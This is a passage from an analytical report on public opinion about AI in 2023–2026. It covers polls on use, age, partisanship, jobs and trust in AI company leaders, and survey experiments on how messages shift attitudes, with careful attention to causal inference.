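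Experience with AI and self-rated knowledge of it can even have opposite relationships with trust. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* describes an experiment in which Americans trusted health professionals less when AI had helped with the diagnosis. The loss of trust was smallest among people who used AI most often and largest among those who said they knew most about it. Combining use and self-rated knowledge into a single measure of "familiarity" would have hidden both results.

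Americans who say they know a lot about AI are also more likely to fear extinction. In the late 2024 poll reported by MarketingProfs, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. In Sweden, by contrast, people who said they knew a lot were more often optimists than sceptics.

Gottfried and colleagues asked respondents how much they had heard or read about AI. Their figures suggest that some of the apparent effect of information comes from people without an opinion.

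| Expected effect on society | Heard a lot | Heard a little | Heard nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 39% | 41% | 25% |
| Positive | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| Both equally | 32% | 31% | 14% |
| Not sure | 8% | 16% | 50% |

Half of the people who had heard nothing about AI were unsure about its effect, which makes this group seem the least pessimistic. Among people who gave an opinion, 51% of those who had heard nothing expected a negative effect, compared with 48% of those who had heard a little and 43% of those who had heard a lot. The 51% figure is rough because only 127 people had heard nothing, but the table doesn't support the idea that people who haven't heard of AI are calm about it. People who had heard more were slightly more hopeful and about as pessimistic.

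### Using AI

In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But non-users seemed more pessimistic in a March 2026 poll by YouGov (2026) and *The Economist*. In that poll, 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all respondents.

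One possible reason for the reversal is that the polls asked about different beliefs. A keen user may think AI could one day destroy humanity and still expect it to help society until then. The mix of users has also changed. In spring 2023, people who often used AI tools were early adopters who probably followed the news about AI, including warnings of extinction. By February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, so avoiding them had become more of a choice. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten non-users called lack of interest a major reason for not using chatbots, and roughly seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

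People who expect little good from AI have less reason to try it, so the lower pessimism of users in 2026 does not show that using AI reassures people. Schwesig, Brich and colleagues, in *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?*, found that the risks and opportunities people saw in AI predicted their willingness to use it. Lee, Jones-Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is using ChatGPT and why?*, built a statistical model in which the balance of perceived risk and benefit influences whether people adopt ChatGPT. But the model assumes this direction of influence, and a correlation is the same whichever variable is treated as the cause.

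*Is Fear Born of Ignorance?* (Sabus, Thurman and Thäsler-Kordonouri, 2025) reports that journalists who saw AI as an opportunity were much more likely to adopt it, and that those whose newsrooms had integrated AI were less likely to see it as a threat. The second result is better evidence that exposure reduces worry, because an editor, rather than each journalist, usually decides what a newsroom installs. But journalists who dislike AI may also avoid or leave such newsrooms, which could produce the same result.

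A third factor could also produce the whole correlation. Suppose 50 of 100 people are enthusiastic about technology, and 80% of them use AI and 20% worry about it. Of the other 50, 20% use AI and 60% worry. Suppose also that using AI has no effect on worry within either group. Then 14 of the 50 users worry (28%), compared with 26 of the 50 non-users (52%), and this 24-point gap comes entirely from enthusiasm. Trust in institutions could produce a correlation in the same way, since people in the medical chatbot study who trusted institutions more saw more benefit in chatbots.

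Researchers can adjust statistically for a third factor, such as enthusiasm for technology, only if they have measured it, and few polls ask about that enthusiasm. A trial that randomly assigns people to use an AI tool avoids this problem, and researchers have run one with ChatGPT.

Americans' use of AI and their pessimism about it have also risen together, Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026. This does not show that use makes people pessimistic, because alarming news or job losses could have outweighed any reassurance from using chatbots.

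### Age, sex and income

Young Americans use chatbots most and are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots and 48% expected a negative effect, compared with 23% and 35% of people aged 65 and over. This pattern could occur even if users were less pessimistic than non-users at every age. Suppose, hypothetically, that 44% of young users and 56% of young non-users were pessimistic, along with 24% of older users and 38% of older non-users. The totals would still round to 48% and 35%. The attitudes of a group that uses AI a lot are therefore a poor guide to how using AI affects a person's attitudes.

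Which age group worries most depends on the question. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, the oldest group was the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (59%, against 55% of adults under 30). Among adults under 30, that share rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, while the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%. Part of the change may come from the attitudes of people who turned 18 in the meantime, since everyone aged 25 to 29 in 2021 had left the age group by 2026.

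Men and women differ most clearly in how they expect AI to affect them personally. Gottfried and colleagues found that 17% of women and 29% of men expected a positive effect, while 33% of women and 27% of men expected a negative one. Whether people have ever used a chatbot does not explain this difference. The share who had was 11 points higher among men in 2024, but by 2026 it was 50% of men and 47% of women. Men did use chatbots more often (27% daily, compared with 20% of women), and more of them had heard a lot about AI (55%, compared with 41% of women).

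Americans with higher incomes were more hopeful. In the upper-income group, 23% expected a positive effect on society and 33% a negative one, compared with 14% and 40% in the lower-income group. Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group that expected more good than harm for themselves, by 41% to 20%, and this difference remained after controlling for sex, age, income and education. These figures cover only Asian adults who speak English. Seven in ten of them used chatbots, so they could be hopeful because they use AI, or use it because they are hopeful.

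### Jobs

More Americans now expect AI to destroy jobs, especially people starting their careers. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected fewer jobs within ten years rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. Among those aged 45 to 59, it rose from 75% to 84%. In Pew's 2026 survey, people aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired, were the least likely to expect job losses over 20 years, at 63%. This fits the idea that people with something to lose worry more, but age is not the same as job exposure, since some working people, such as plumbers, may also have little to fear.

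Exposure to AI need not make people reject it altogether. In a May 2026 YouGov poll (YouGov, 2026), young adults were more likely than older Americans to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on, but also more likely to believe that it would produce economic gains for everyone. YouGov also found that 43% of Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, close to the 41% of all adults who were.

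In a survey of 18- to 34-year-olds by Axios and the polling company Generation Lab, 27% said that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer had replaced them with AI. According to Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), research suggests that the actual share of job losses caused by AI is smaller, and the answers reflect suspicion and mistrust. That may be so, but the question also counts acquaintances' job losses. If 1% of people had lost a job to AI, and each respondent knew the work history of 30 others, about 27% of respondents would know of at least one case, counting themselves (1 − 0.99³¹ = 0.27). The answers could therefore be accurate even if such losses were rare, although few workers can know for certain why their employer let them go.

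### News and films

Researchers who study media coverage of AI usually count topics or classify articles as positive or negative. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises an earlier analysis that found more positive than negative news coverage. The public is less hopeful than this would suggest, perhaps because a few vivid stories influence people more than the average tone does. Ten positive articles about medical scans may not offset one about a machine that escaped its makers.

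A content analysis shows what journalists published, but not who read it, whether they believed it, or what they thought beforehand. Kim and Jung (2025) compared Korean news about ChatGPT with public comments. The news amplified the risks, as the theory of social amplification predicts, but the public discussion differed from the coverage. The influence of the news remained largely within particular "stations", the theory's word for the groups that pass information on. Comments are closer to public opinion than articles are, but people who post them are self-selected and probably have stronger views than those who only read.

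Surveys that ask the same people what they read and what they fear can show whether the two are linked but, like surveys of AI use, can't show which causes the other. Someone who reads a lot about rogue AI may have become worried by reading, or may have chosen those articles because they were already worried. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) lists media framing, knowledge and closeness to the technology among its proposed causes of how people see AI.

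Few Americans think first of science fiction when asked about AI. When Gottfried and colleagues asked what technology first came to mind, about three in ten respondents mentioned chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. These answers don't show whether films increase worry, because someone who thinks of a film first may be frightened by it or may consider AI a fantasy. Films could also shape the beliefs of people who think of chatbots first.

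### When the parties separated

In YouGov's September 2026 poll, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious, with independents (45%) in between. Republicans had been the more worried party in 2023, when 59% of them and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Both figures include independents who lean towards the party. By June 2025 the parties were level.

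At first, liberals were also no more worried than conservatives about extinction. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in the latest figures, published by 15 September 2026. Other polls had already found modest gaps, including EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, a 2025 poll by an energy research institute at the University of Chicago. The table lists these results in order, and a positive gap means the left is more worried.

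| Date | Poll | Worried answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2023 | YouGov | Worried that AI will end humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |
| June 2025 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2025 | EPIC | AI will hurt the economy more than help it | 38% | 32% | +6 |
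| February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues | Negative effect on society | 43% | 37% | +6 |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| May 2026 | YouGov | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| By 15 September 2026 | YouGov | Worried that AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | +17 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov | Risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |

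The gap in its present direction therefore opened shortly before mid-2025 or later, and was visible in several polls by spring 2026. Only two of the questions appear twice, so the steady growth in the last column may partly come from differences in wording. The two repeated questions are better evidence of change. On Pew's, Republicans became less worried and Democrats more worried. On YouGov's question about extinction, worry hardly changed among conservatives but rose by 19 points among liberals, who therefore account for almost all of the new gap.

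Democrats' and Republicans' opinions of AI companies diverged over a similar period. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, the two groups had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans' views had improved and Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. The newspaper adds that Donald Trump's administration, which took office in January 2025, has promoted AI and reduced federal oversight of it.

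The timing fits the idea that Democrats turned against a technology they associate with Trump, but job losses and the companies' conduct could also be causes. Each poll interviews new people, so some of the change could come from people switching parties. Cultural cognition could explain why people suspicious of large firms now worry more, but it doesn't explain why Republicans worried more in 2023. Independents don't always fall between the parties. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in April 2026, 64% of independents had an unfavourable view of AI, compared with 61% of Democrats.

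### Trump's "hoax" remark

On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. YouGov had published its figures of 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives by the next day, so most of the interviews must have taken place before the remark. The remark therefore cannot have caused the 17-point gap.

The poll that found a 24-point gap between the parties began four days after Trump's remark. It asked about serious risks of any kind and compared parties, while the earlier poll asked about extinction and compared liberals with conservatives, so the seven-point difference between their gaps shouldn't be credited to him. Nobody knows how many Republicans would have called the risks very serious a week before. The Economist/YouGov (2026) lists 1,401 registered voters in the September poll. If at least 400 came from each party, the margin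 of error for the difference between them would be at most about seven points, and the 24-point gap would be too large to be chance.

Even if polls asked the same questions before and after 14 September, the cause of any change would be uncertain. Republicans heard conflicting messages that month, because Elon Musk supported Dario Amodei's call for AI companies to slow down. If Democrats became more worried, they could have been reacting against Trump or agreeing with Amodei. Trump may also have repeated what many of his supporters already believed, since fewer than half of conservatives were worried about extinction even in 2023. A small effect would be hard to detect, because two polls with 400 Republicans each would probably miss any change of less than about seven points.

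## Whom people trust about AI

When Donald Trump and Elon Musk contradicted each other about AI in September 2026, very few of the Americans who heard them could examine an AI system and work out who was right, so most had to decide whom to believe. Surveys show that Americans have little trust in their government or in the heads of AI companies. People in most countries have much more confidence in universities.

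### Why trust should matter

According to *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, trust matters especially when one group faces a danger and another group controls it. A rock climber relies mainly on her own skill, but someone who lives beside a chemical plant relies on its managers, safety inspectors and the experts who would explain a leak. Advanced AI is more like the chemical plant, because a few companies build the systems and everyone else lives with the results.

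Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, proposed that people place social trust in those who seem to share their values, and that this trust makes a technology seem more beneficial and less risky. They reported that this model fitted Zürich students' opinions of pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener very well.

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, then studied which hazards trust matters for. They had 91 people rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazards, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities that managed it. For hazards people knew little about, those with more trust saw much less risk and more benefit, but for hazards they knew a lot about, trust had no significant relationship with either. The inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit also weakened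 once the researchers controlled for trust. The affect heuristic explains that relationship by how much people like a technology, but part of it may come from how much they trust whoever is in charge of it.

Most people know little about how AI works, so this finding would make trust very important for AI. But it did not hold up when Pauer and colleagues repeated the study in 2022 with 1,070 people and 33 hazards. Again, people who trusted the authorities more saw less risk, but the relationship was slightly stronger among those who felt they knew a lot. For them, one standard deviation more trust went with 0.18 standard deviations less perceived risk, compared with 0.15 for people who felt they knew little. The difference is so small that knowledge hardly seems to affect the relationship. The original result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or the internet may have changed how people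 use trust.

In an unplanned analysis, Pauer and colleagues also found that trust mattered more to people who felt they had too little control over a hazard, though the difference was again small (0.13 against 0.10). This would apply to AI, which few people feel able to influence.

AI was not among the 33 hazards, and the closest to it was social media. Participants rated their knowledge of social media at 5.7 on a seven-point scale, higher than for any other hazard except smoking, but their confidence in the authorities regulating it at only 2.8, the third lowest on the list.

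### Motives and competence

Risk researchers distinguish trust in someone's motives from confidence in their competence. For example, a driver may think a mechanic is skilled but suspect him of inventing faults. *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) tested whether the two kinds of trust have separate effects on how people use advice.

Researchers asked 152 students in London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining and taking heroin. For each estimate, the students received figures from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One source's figures typically missed the true value by about 5% and the other's by about 20%. For the first 16 estimates, the students also saw the correct answer, so they could learn which source was more accurate. For the next 16, they saw only the two sources' figures.

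The students had also given their opinions on five statements, such as that money matters more than most things. They saw a photograph of a representative of each source and read that one representative agreed with them on all five and the other disagreed on all five.

Students relied more on the accurate source and, independently of accuracy, more on the source whose representative shared their values. On a scale where 0.5 means equal trust in both sources, the accurate source scored about 0.60 based on how students used the advice and about 0.56 based on how much they said they trusted it. People may therefore rely on a source somewhat more than they admit. The students also trusted representatives of their own sex and age group more.

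Seeing the correct answers helped these students, but people can't see the correct answers about the worst dangers of AI, such as the true probability of extinction. They can check whether a company leader's forecasts of AI progress came true, but that doesn't show whether the leader would admit a danger that might hurt sales. Judgements about motives and shared values probably have more influence on whom people believe about catastrophe. This could be one reason a president's opinion about AI matters to his voters even though he has no expertise in it.

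### Whether trust comes first

Someone who fears losing her job to AI may distrust the companies that sell it for that reason alone. Her distrust would then result from her attitude to AI, not explain it. In a review of the research, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) concludes that most studies are surveys, which provide limited information about cause and effect. He calls for experiments that test whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or follows from them. He also concludes that the importance of trust varies across hazards and groups of people.

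Studies of other risks give some support to both directions, with beliefs about a risk affecting trust and trust affecting how people respond to a risk. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, cite research in which hearing about the risks of nanotechnology lowered people's trust in industry leaders. They also cite evidence that people's existing attitudes influence which sources they trust on climate change. In the other direction, Pauer and colleagues cite a study that measured trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. That trust predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards.

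The best American data on trust and AI come from the 2023 AIMS survey. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who trusted AI companies more saw less risk in AI (a correlation of −0.39). The correlation was −0.31 for trust in governments and −0.43 for trust in AI systems themselves. Trust in companies accounts for about 15% of the variation in perceived risk, nearly twice the share that demographic traits accounted for in Clearer Thinking's survey. But respondents answered all the questions at once, so either the trust or the view of AI's risk could have come first. Those who trusted companies also tended to trust governments (a correlation of 0.68), so much of the pattern may reflect a general readiness to trust.

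Even if trust affects perceived risk, more trust doesn't necessarily mean less worry. Bearth and Siegrist describe a Covid-19 study in which people with high general trust saw less risk of infection, while people with high social trust saw more. This is probably because the authorities were warning about the virus, so people who relied on them had reason to worry. Likewise, whether trust makes people more or less afraid of AI should depend on whether they trust a worried scientist or a reassuring company.

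High trust also has a drawback. According to a review that Bearth and Siegrist cite, people who trusted the authorities more were less willing to take their own precautions against floods and earthquakes.

### Companies, governments and parties

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, only 3% of Americans said they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 21% had some, 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none. Three years earlier, the Sentience Institute reported from its AIMS survey that 23% of American adults trusted AI companies to put safety before profits, and 27% trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of its current and future versions. These two questions are mainly about motives and competence respectively, so Americans seem to doubt both.

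Almost the same share of respondents trusted companies in both polls, but a larger share distrusted them in Quinnipiac's. AIMS let people answer "not sure", and the average score that Bullock and colleagues report for its question about profits implies that about half of respondents said no and about a quarter were unsure. Quinnipiac's 74% with little or no trust probably includes many people who would have chosen "not sure" in 2023, so the difference doesn't show that distrust rose by 24 points.

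Respondents to the AIMS survey trusted governments even less than companies, with averages of 3.1 and 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement with the statement "I trust chatbots" averaged 3.8, and the score for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, was 4.0. Americans may trust AI systems more than the companies that make them or the governments that regulate them. The comparison is rough, though, because respondents rated institutions on a scale from "not at all" to "very much" and AI systems on a scale of agreement, where 4 is neutral.

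Many Americans who distrust governments may still consider them capable. On average, AIMS respondents leaned towards agreeing that governments have the power to enforce rules on AI development effectively (4.8 out of 7). People who hold both views presumably doubt that politicians will use this power well. As with the machines, the two scales differ, and people tend to agree with statements they are shown, so the gap between 3.1 and 4.8 is probably smaller than it looks.

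Few Americans saw either main party as having an advantage on AI in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Some of them wanted more regulation, including a Utah science teacher who complained that companies could do whatever they wanted, but others may have had different reasons. Most people in the poll still wanted the government to keep AI under human control, so disapproval of the president isn't the same as distrust of government.

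### Confidence in different countries

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers 47 countries and more kinds of institution than the American polls. Respondents rated their confidence in each kind of institution to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. The table shows the percentages with high and low confidence, and the rest had moderate confidence.

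| Institution | High, advanced economies | Low, advanced economies | High, emerging economies | Low, emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 50 | 15 | 58 | 12 |
| Healthcare institutions | 41 | 22 | 47 | 20 |
| Big technology companies | 30 | 36 | 55 | 16 |
| Other commercial organisations | 23 | 40 | 39 | 25 |
| National government | 26 | 42 | 39 | 35 |

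The researchers usually combine moderate and high confidence, which makes every institution look better. By that measure, 64% of people in advanced economies have confidence in big technology companies, but fewer than half of them have high confidence. The American figure, between 46% and 60%, is still about twice the share who told Quinnipiac they trusted AI company leaders. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer and asked about leaders of AI companies, while the global study asked about familiar firms such as Apple and Google. The global study's interviews also took place before the alarming news of 2026.

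People's confidence in big technology companies varies widely by country. In China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, more than 90% of people had at least moderate confidence in them, compared with 46% in New Zealand. In Norway, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and China, between 65% and 90% had at least moderate confidence in their government's use of AI. In 13 other countries, including the United States, Italy, Japan and Argentina, at least half had low confidence in it. People may hesitate to criticise the government in some high-scoring countries, but this can't explain Norway's high score.

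*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The samples may explain part of this gap. In emerging economies 80% of respondents used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones, and 80% seems too high for whole populations that include many people who are rarely online. The gap in trust remained, however, after the researchers controlled for age and education. In all 47 countries, people trusted the technical ability of AI more than its safety or its effects on society, which resembles the distinction between competence and motives.

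People in emerging economies were about as concerned about AI's risks as people in advanced economies (78% and 79% on average), even though they had more confidence in institutions. Concern was lowest in China (67%) and highest in Greece (87%), where at least half of people had low confidence in their government, which does fit the idea that confidence in institutions reduces fear. But the two groups of countries differed more in how they saw AI's benefits. Half of people in emerging economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 38% in advanced economies. Trust in institutions may therefore make AI seem more useful without making it seem much safer.

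The study's statistical model of individual answers gave a similar result. Confidence in institutions, combined with the belief that existing rules are sufficient, was by far the strongest predictor of trust in AI, with a weight of 0.62. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23, and concern about risks only −0.08. But a person who simply likes AI might give high scores to the technology, the companies and the rules, which could explain part of the link.

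### Scientists, journalists and friends

Respondents in the global study trusted universities most to develop and use AI, but they did not say whether they would believe a professor's estimate of the risk of extinction. Bearth and Siegrist warn against treating these two kinds of trust as the same, because people can trust someone in one role and not in another. For example, people may trust a news article about a chemical while doubting that a journalist can determine whether the chemical is harmful.

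Scientists can influence which dangers people think about. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2019 argument that experts' public statements raise awareness of threats such as existential risk, and that this awareness may depend more on what experts discuss than on actual incidents. That argument is weaker after the rogue-agent reports of 2026, because people can now judge events as well as opinions.

Research on other hazards suggests that friends and family are especially persuasive. According to Bearth and Siegrist, people are more likely to trust information from friends and relatives than from organisations or experts they don't know, because shared values and familiarity are easier to see in a friend's post than in an official statement. During a severe episode of air pollution in Singapore, people's trust in social media influenced how they felt about the haze, but their trust in newspapers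 and television did not. A friend who shares a frightening story about AI may therefore have more influence than the researcher quoted in it, even if the friend knows nothing about the subject.

AI is also making it harder for people to judge what they read about AI. In the global study, 70% of people found online information hard to trust because they couldn't tell whether it was real or AI-generated. Only 47% felt confident they could identify misinformation made with AI. Some people may rely more on sources they already know, and others may doubt accurate reports of incidents.

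### Leaders who warn about their own product

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and other heads of AI companies, who are among the least trusted people in American public life, warned about their own industry and called for a slowdown. Bearth and Siegrist note that the same organisation can create a risk, regulate it and inform the public about it, and that people may trust it differently in each role. Many people would trust a drug company to develop a safe medicine but not to set the rules for medicines. AI company leaders likewise build the systems, describe the dangers and propose the rules.

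Research on trust supports two opposite predictions about such warnings. People should fear a hazard more when they distrust those who manage it, but they should also discount what a distrusted source tells them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% held both views. Distrust does not stop people from worrying about the danger the leaders describe, although they may have learned to worry from someone else.

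The warnings can be understood as admissions against the speakers' own interests. People are more likely to believe a statement that harms the speaker than one that helps, as when a tobacco executive admits that smoking kills. Bearth and Siegrist describe a similar case after Fukushima, when Angela Merkel, the German chancellor and until then a strong supporter of nuclear power, said she was no longer willing to accept its remaining risk. They think her statement made the public more worried about nuclear power. But they also think German politicians changed position partly because they feared losing public trust just before an election, which suggests that a statement that seems to go against a speaker's interests can serve another interest.

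How much AI leaders lose by giving warnings is therefore important evidence of their sincerity. They do not seem to have lost many customers, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. Amodei proposed a joint slowdown, which would hurt each company less than slowing down alone. This doesn't show that he was insincere, because a leader who believed the race was dangerous would also prefer a joint slowdown. The race would continue if only one company stopped. The Anthropic researcher who resigned in protest gave up a job, so that warning is better evidence of sincerity.

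Critics can also see the warnings as marketing, because a product that might overpower humanity would have to be extremely capable, which may excite investors. The heads of AI companies have a reason to exaggerate, and they have predicted AGI much earlier than the industry employees on the LEAP panel. But Todd found that the leaders' forecasts of recent progress were only slightly too optimistic, so their claims about capability were mostly not empty advertising. Independent opinion on the danger is divided. Many AI researchers who have less to gain from exaggerating also see a real risk of extinction, but superforecasters see a much lower risk.

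The warnings do not seem to have worked as advertising to the public, since more than half of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. But a company could become less popular with the public and still impress the investors and large firms that provide most of its money.

The leaders may also want rules that favour them. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half, so the large company could gain by losing a competitor. A rule that applied only to the largest developers would have the opposite effect, so a leader who supports one is harder to accuse of this motive. Similarly, the leading companies would keep their lead if every company had to stop, but rivals could catch up if only the leading companies stopped. The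 details of a proposal, and what a company's lobbyists say about it in private, are better evidence of its motives than a speech in favour of regulation.

The same leader may be sincerely afraid, enjoy the attention and prefer rules that hurt competitors. The warnings could be correct whatever the motive behind them.

Polls on general trust do not show whether people who distrust AI leaders think they exaggerate the danger to sell their products or hide how bad it is. A warning should leave people with the first view unmoved and alarm those with the second, yet both groups would give Quinnipiac the same answer. The AIMS result on safety and profits suggests that the second view is common, since people who expect companies to neglect safety are unlikely to think that the danger is invented. Pollsters could find out by asking whether company leaders overstate or understate the risks of AI.

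## Experiments that try to change people's minds

Survey experiments can test whether a message, such as a warning from an AI company leader, changes people's minds, which an opinion poll cannot. Researchers randomly assign people to see different texts, so the groups have about the same mix of ages, politics and earlier beliefs. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text is the cause. Researchers have used this method to test forecasts, headlines, politicians' statements and half an hour with ChatGPT. Most of these changed what people said about AI a few minutes later. There is much less evidence that the changes last or that people act on them.

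### Telling people when AI will take jobs

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an earlier date for advanced AI makes people more worried. Research on psychological distance suggests it should, because people picture near events more concretely than distant ones.

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups each read that experts expected "transformative AI" in a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and that it could replace people in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. A control group got no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about job loss. They also rated policies, including a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone), limits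 on automation, and money for retraining.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) found that shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those groups were more concerned than the control group about technology causing unemployment, but their views on policy did not differ. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry by itself, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

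Combining groups can reveal an effect that each group is too small to show. If each group had 610 people, a text would have to move the answers to an evenly split yes-or-no question by about 5.6 percentage points before researchers could rule out chance. For the three groups together, 4.6 points would be enough. The result for 2060 does not show that the distant date had more effect than 2026, because in a single group a six-point rise would pass the test and a nearly identical five-point rise would fail it.

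Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the 2060 forecast more credible. Anyone who read in March 2024 that AI would replace teachers and nurses by 2026 had good reason to doubt it, and by late 2026 AI had not had a large effect on employment. But the experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts. Doubt about the forecasts also can't explain why reading one raised concern without changing views on policy.

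People may have made up their minds before they read anything. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". Most Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so they learn little from another forecast of job losses. Opinions about basic income probably depend more on what people think of taxes and welfare than on when they expect AI to arrive. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes a similar result from earlier experiments by Zhang, in which information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences. In another experiment the paper describes, information about technological risks made people more willing to slow technology down, but no more willing to compensate those who lose from it.

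Many people also see job loss from AI as a problem for other people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. If that is the obstacle, a more personal threat should have more effect. Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that the videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

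A single short text may be too weak to change people's minds, but other short texts have changed opinions about AI. The best explanation is that Americans' views on these policies hardly depend on when they expect AI to take jobs, since Zhang found the same gap between beliefs and policy preferences in separate experiments. Personal relevance may matter too, although it is unclear from Anelli's videos whether the worker's own occupation or the video itself had the effect.

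### Good news and bad news

Longer texts can change general attitudes to AI considerably. In an experiment published in *Science Communication* (2025), researchers recruited 3,165 Americans from an online panel that matched the census on traits such as age, sex and education. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a made-up news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Others read one of the same length on the harm AI would do in those areas.

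Participants rated AI's future effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life from 1 to 7. The hopeful article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the gloomy one lowered it by 0.80. The gloomy article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and reduced belief that science solves problems, while the hopeful article had no clear effect on either. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues tested single-sentence texts, which had little effect. Support for AI development was 59% after a positive sentence, 55% after a negative one and 58% after none.

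The comparison with the control group has a weakness, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and people in the control group had no article to skip. The final analysis included 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read the hopeful article and 877 who read the gloomy one. If the groups started out equal in size, about a third of the article readers were removed, leaving the more patient ones, while impatient people stayed in the control group. The same filter applied to readers of both articles, so the 1.2-point difference between them is sound evidence that content matters. The claim that bad news has twice the effect of good news is less secure, because it depends on the control group's average.

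### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as spreading false information or repeating social biases. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 self-selected online participants, most of them American and 1,500 of them British.

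In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. They then asked participants whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the effect would be.

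Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They did not consistently make people take present harms less seriously, and in February they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. The affect heuristic would predict the increase for present harms, since people who feel worse about AI in general should expect more harm of every kind.

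One result supported the critics. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. Even if all of them were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so the researchers applied a stricter test, which the May result narrowly failed. In June, with 4,800 participants, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference well within the range of chance. The June data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction among those participants was small.

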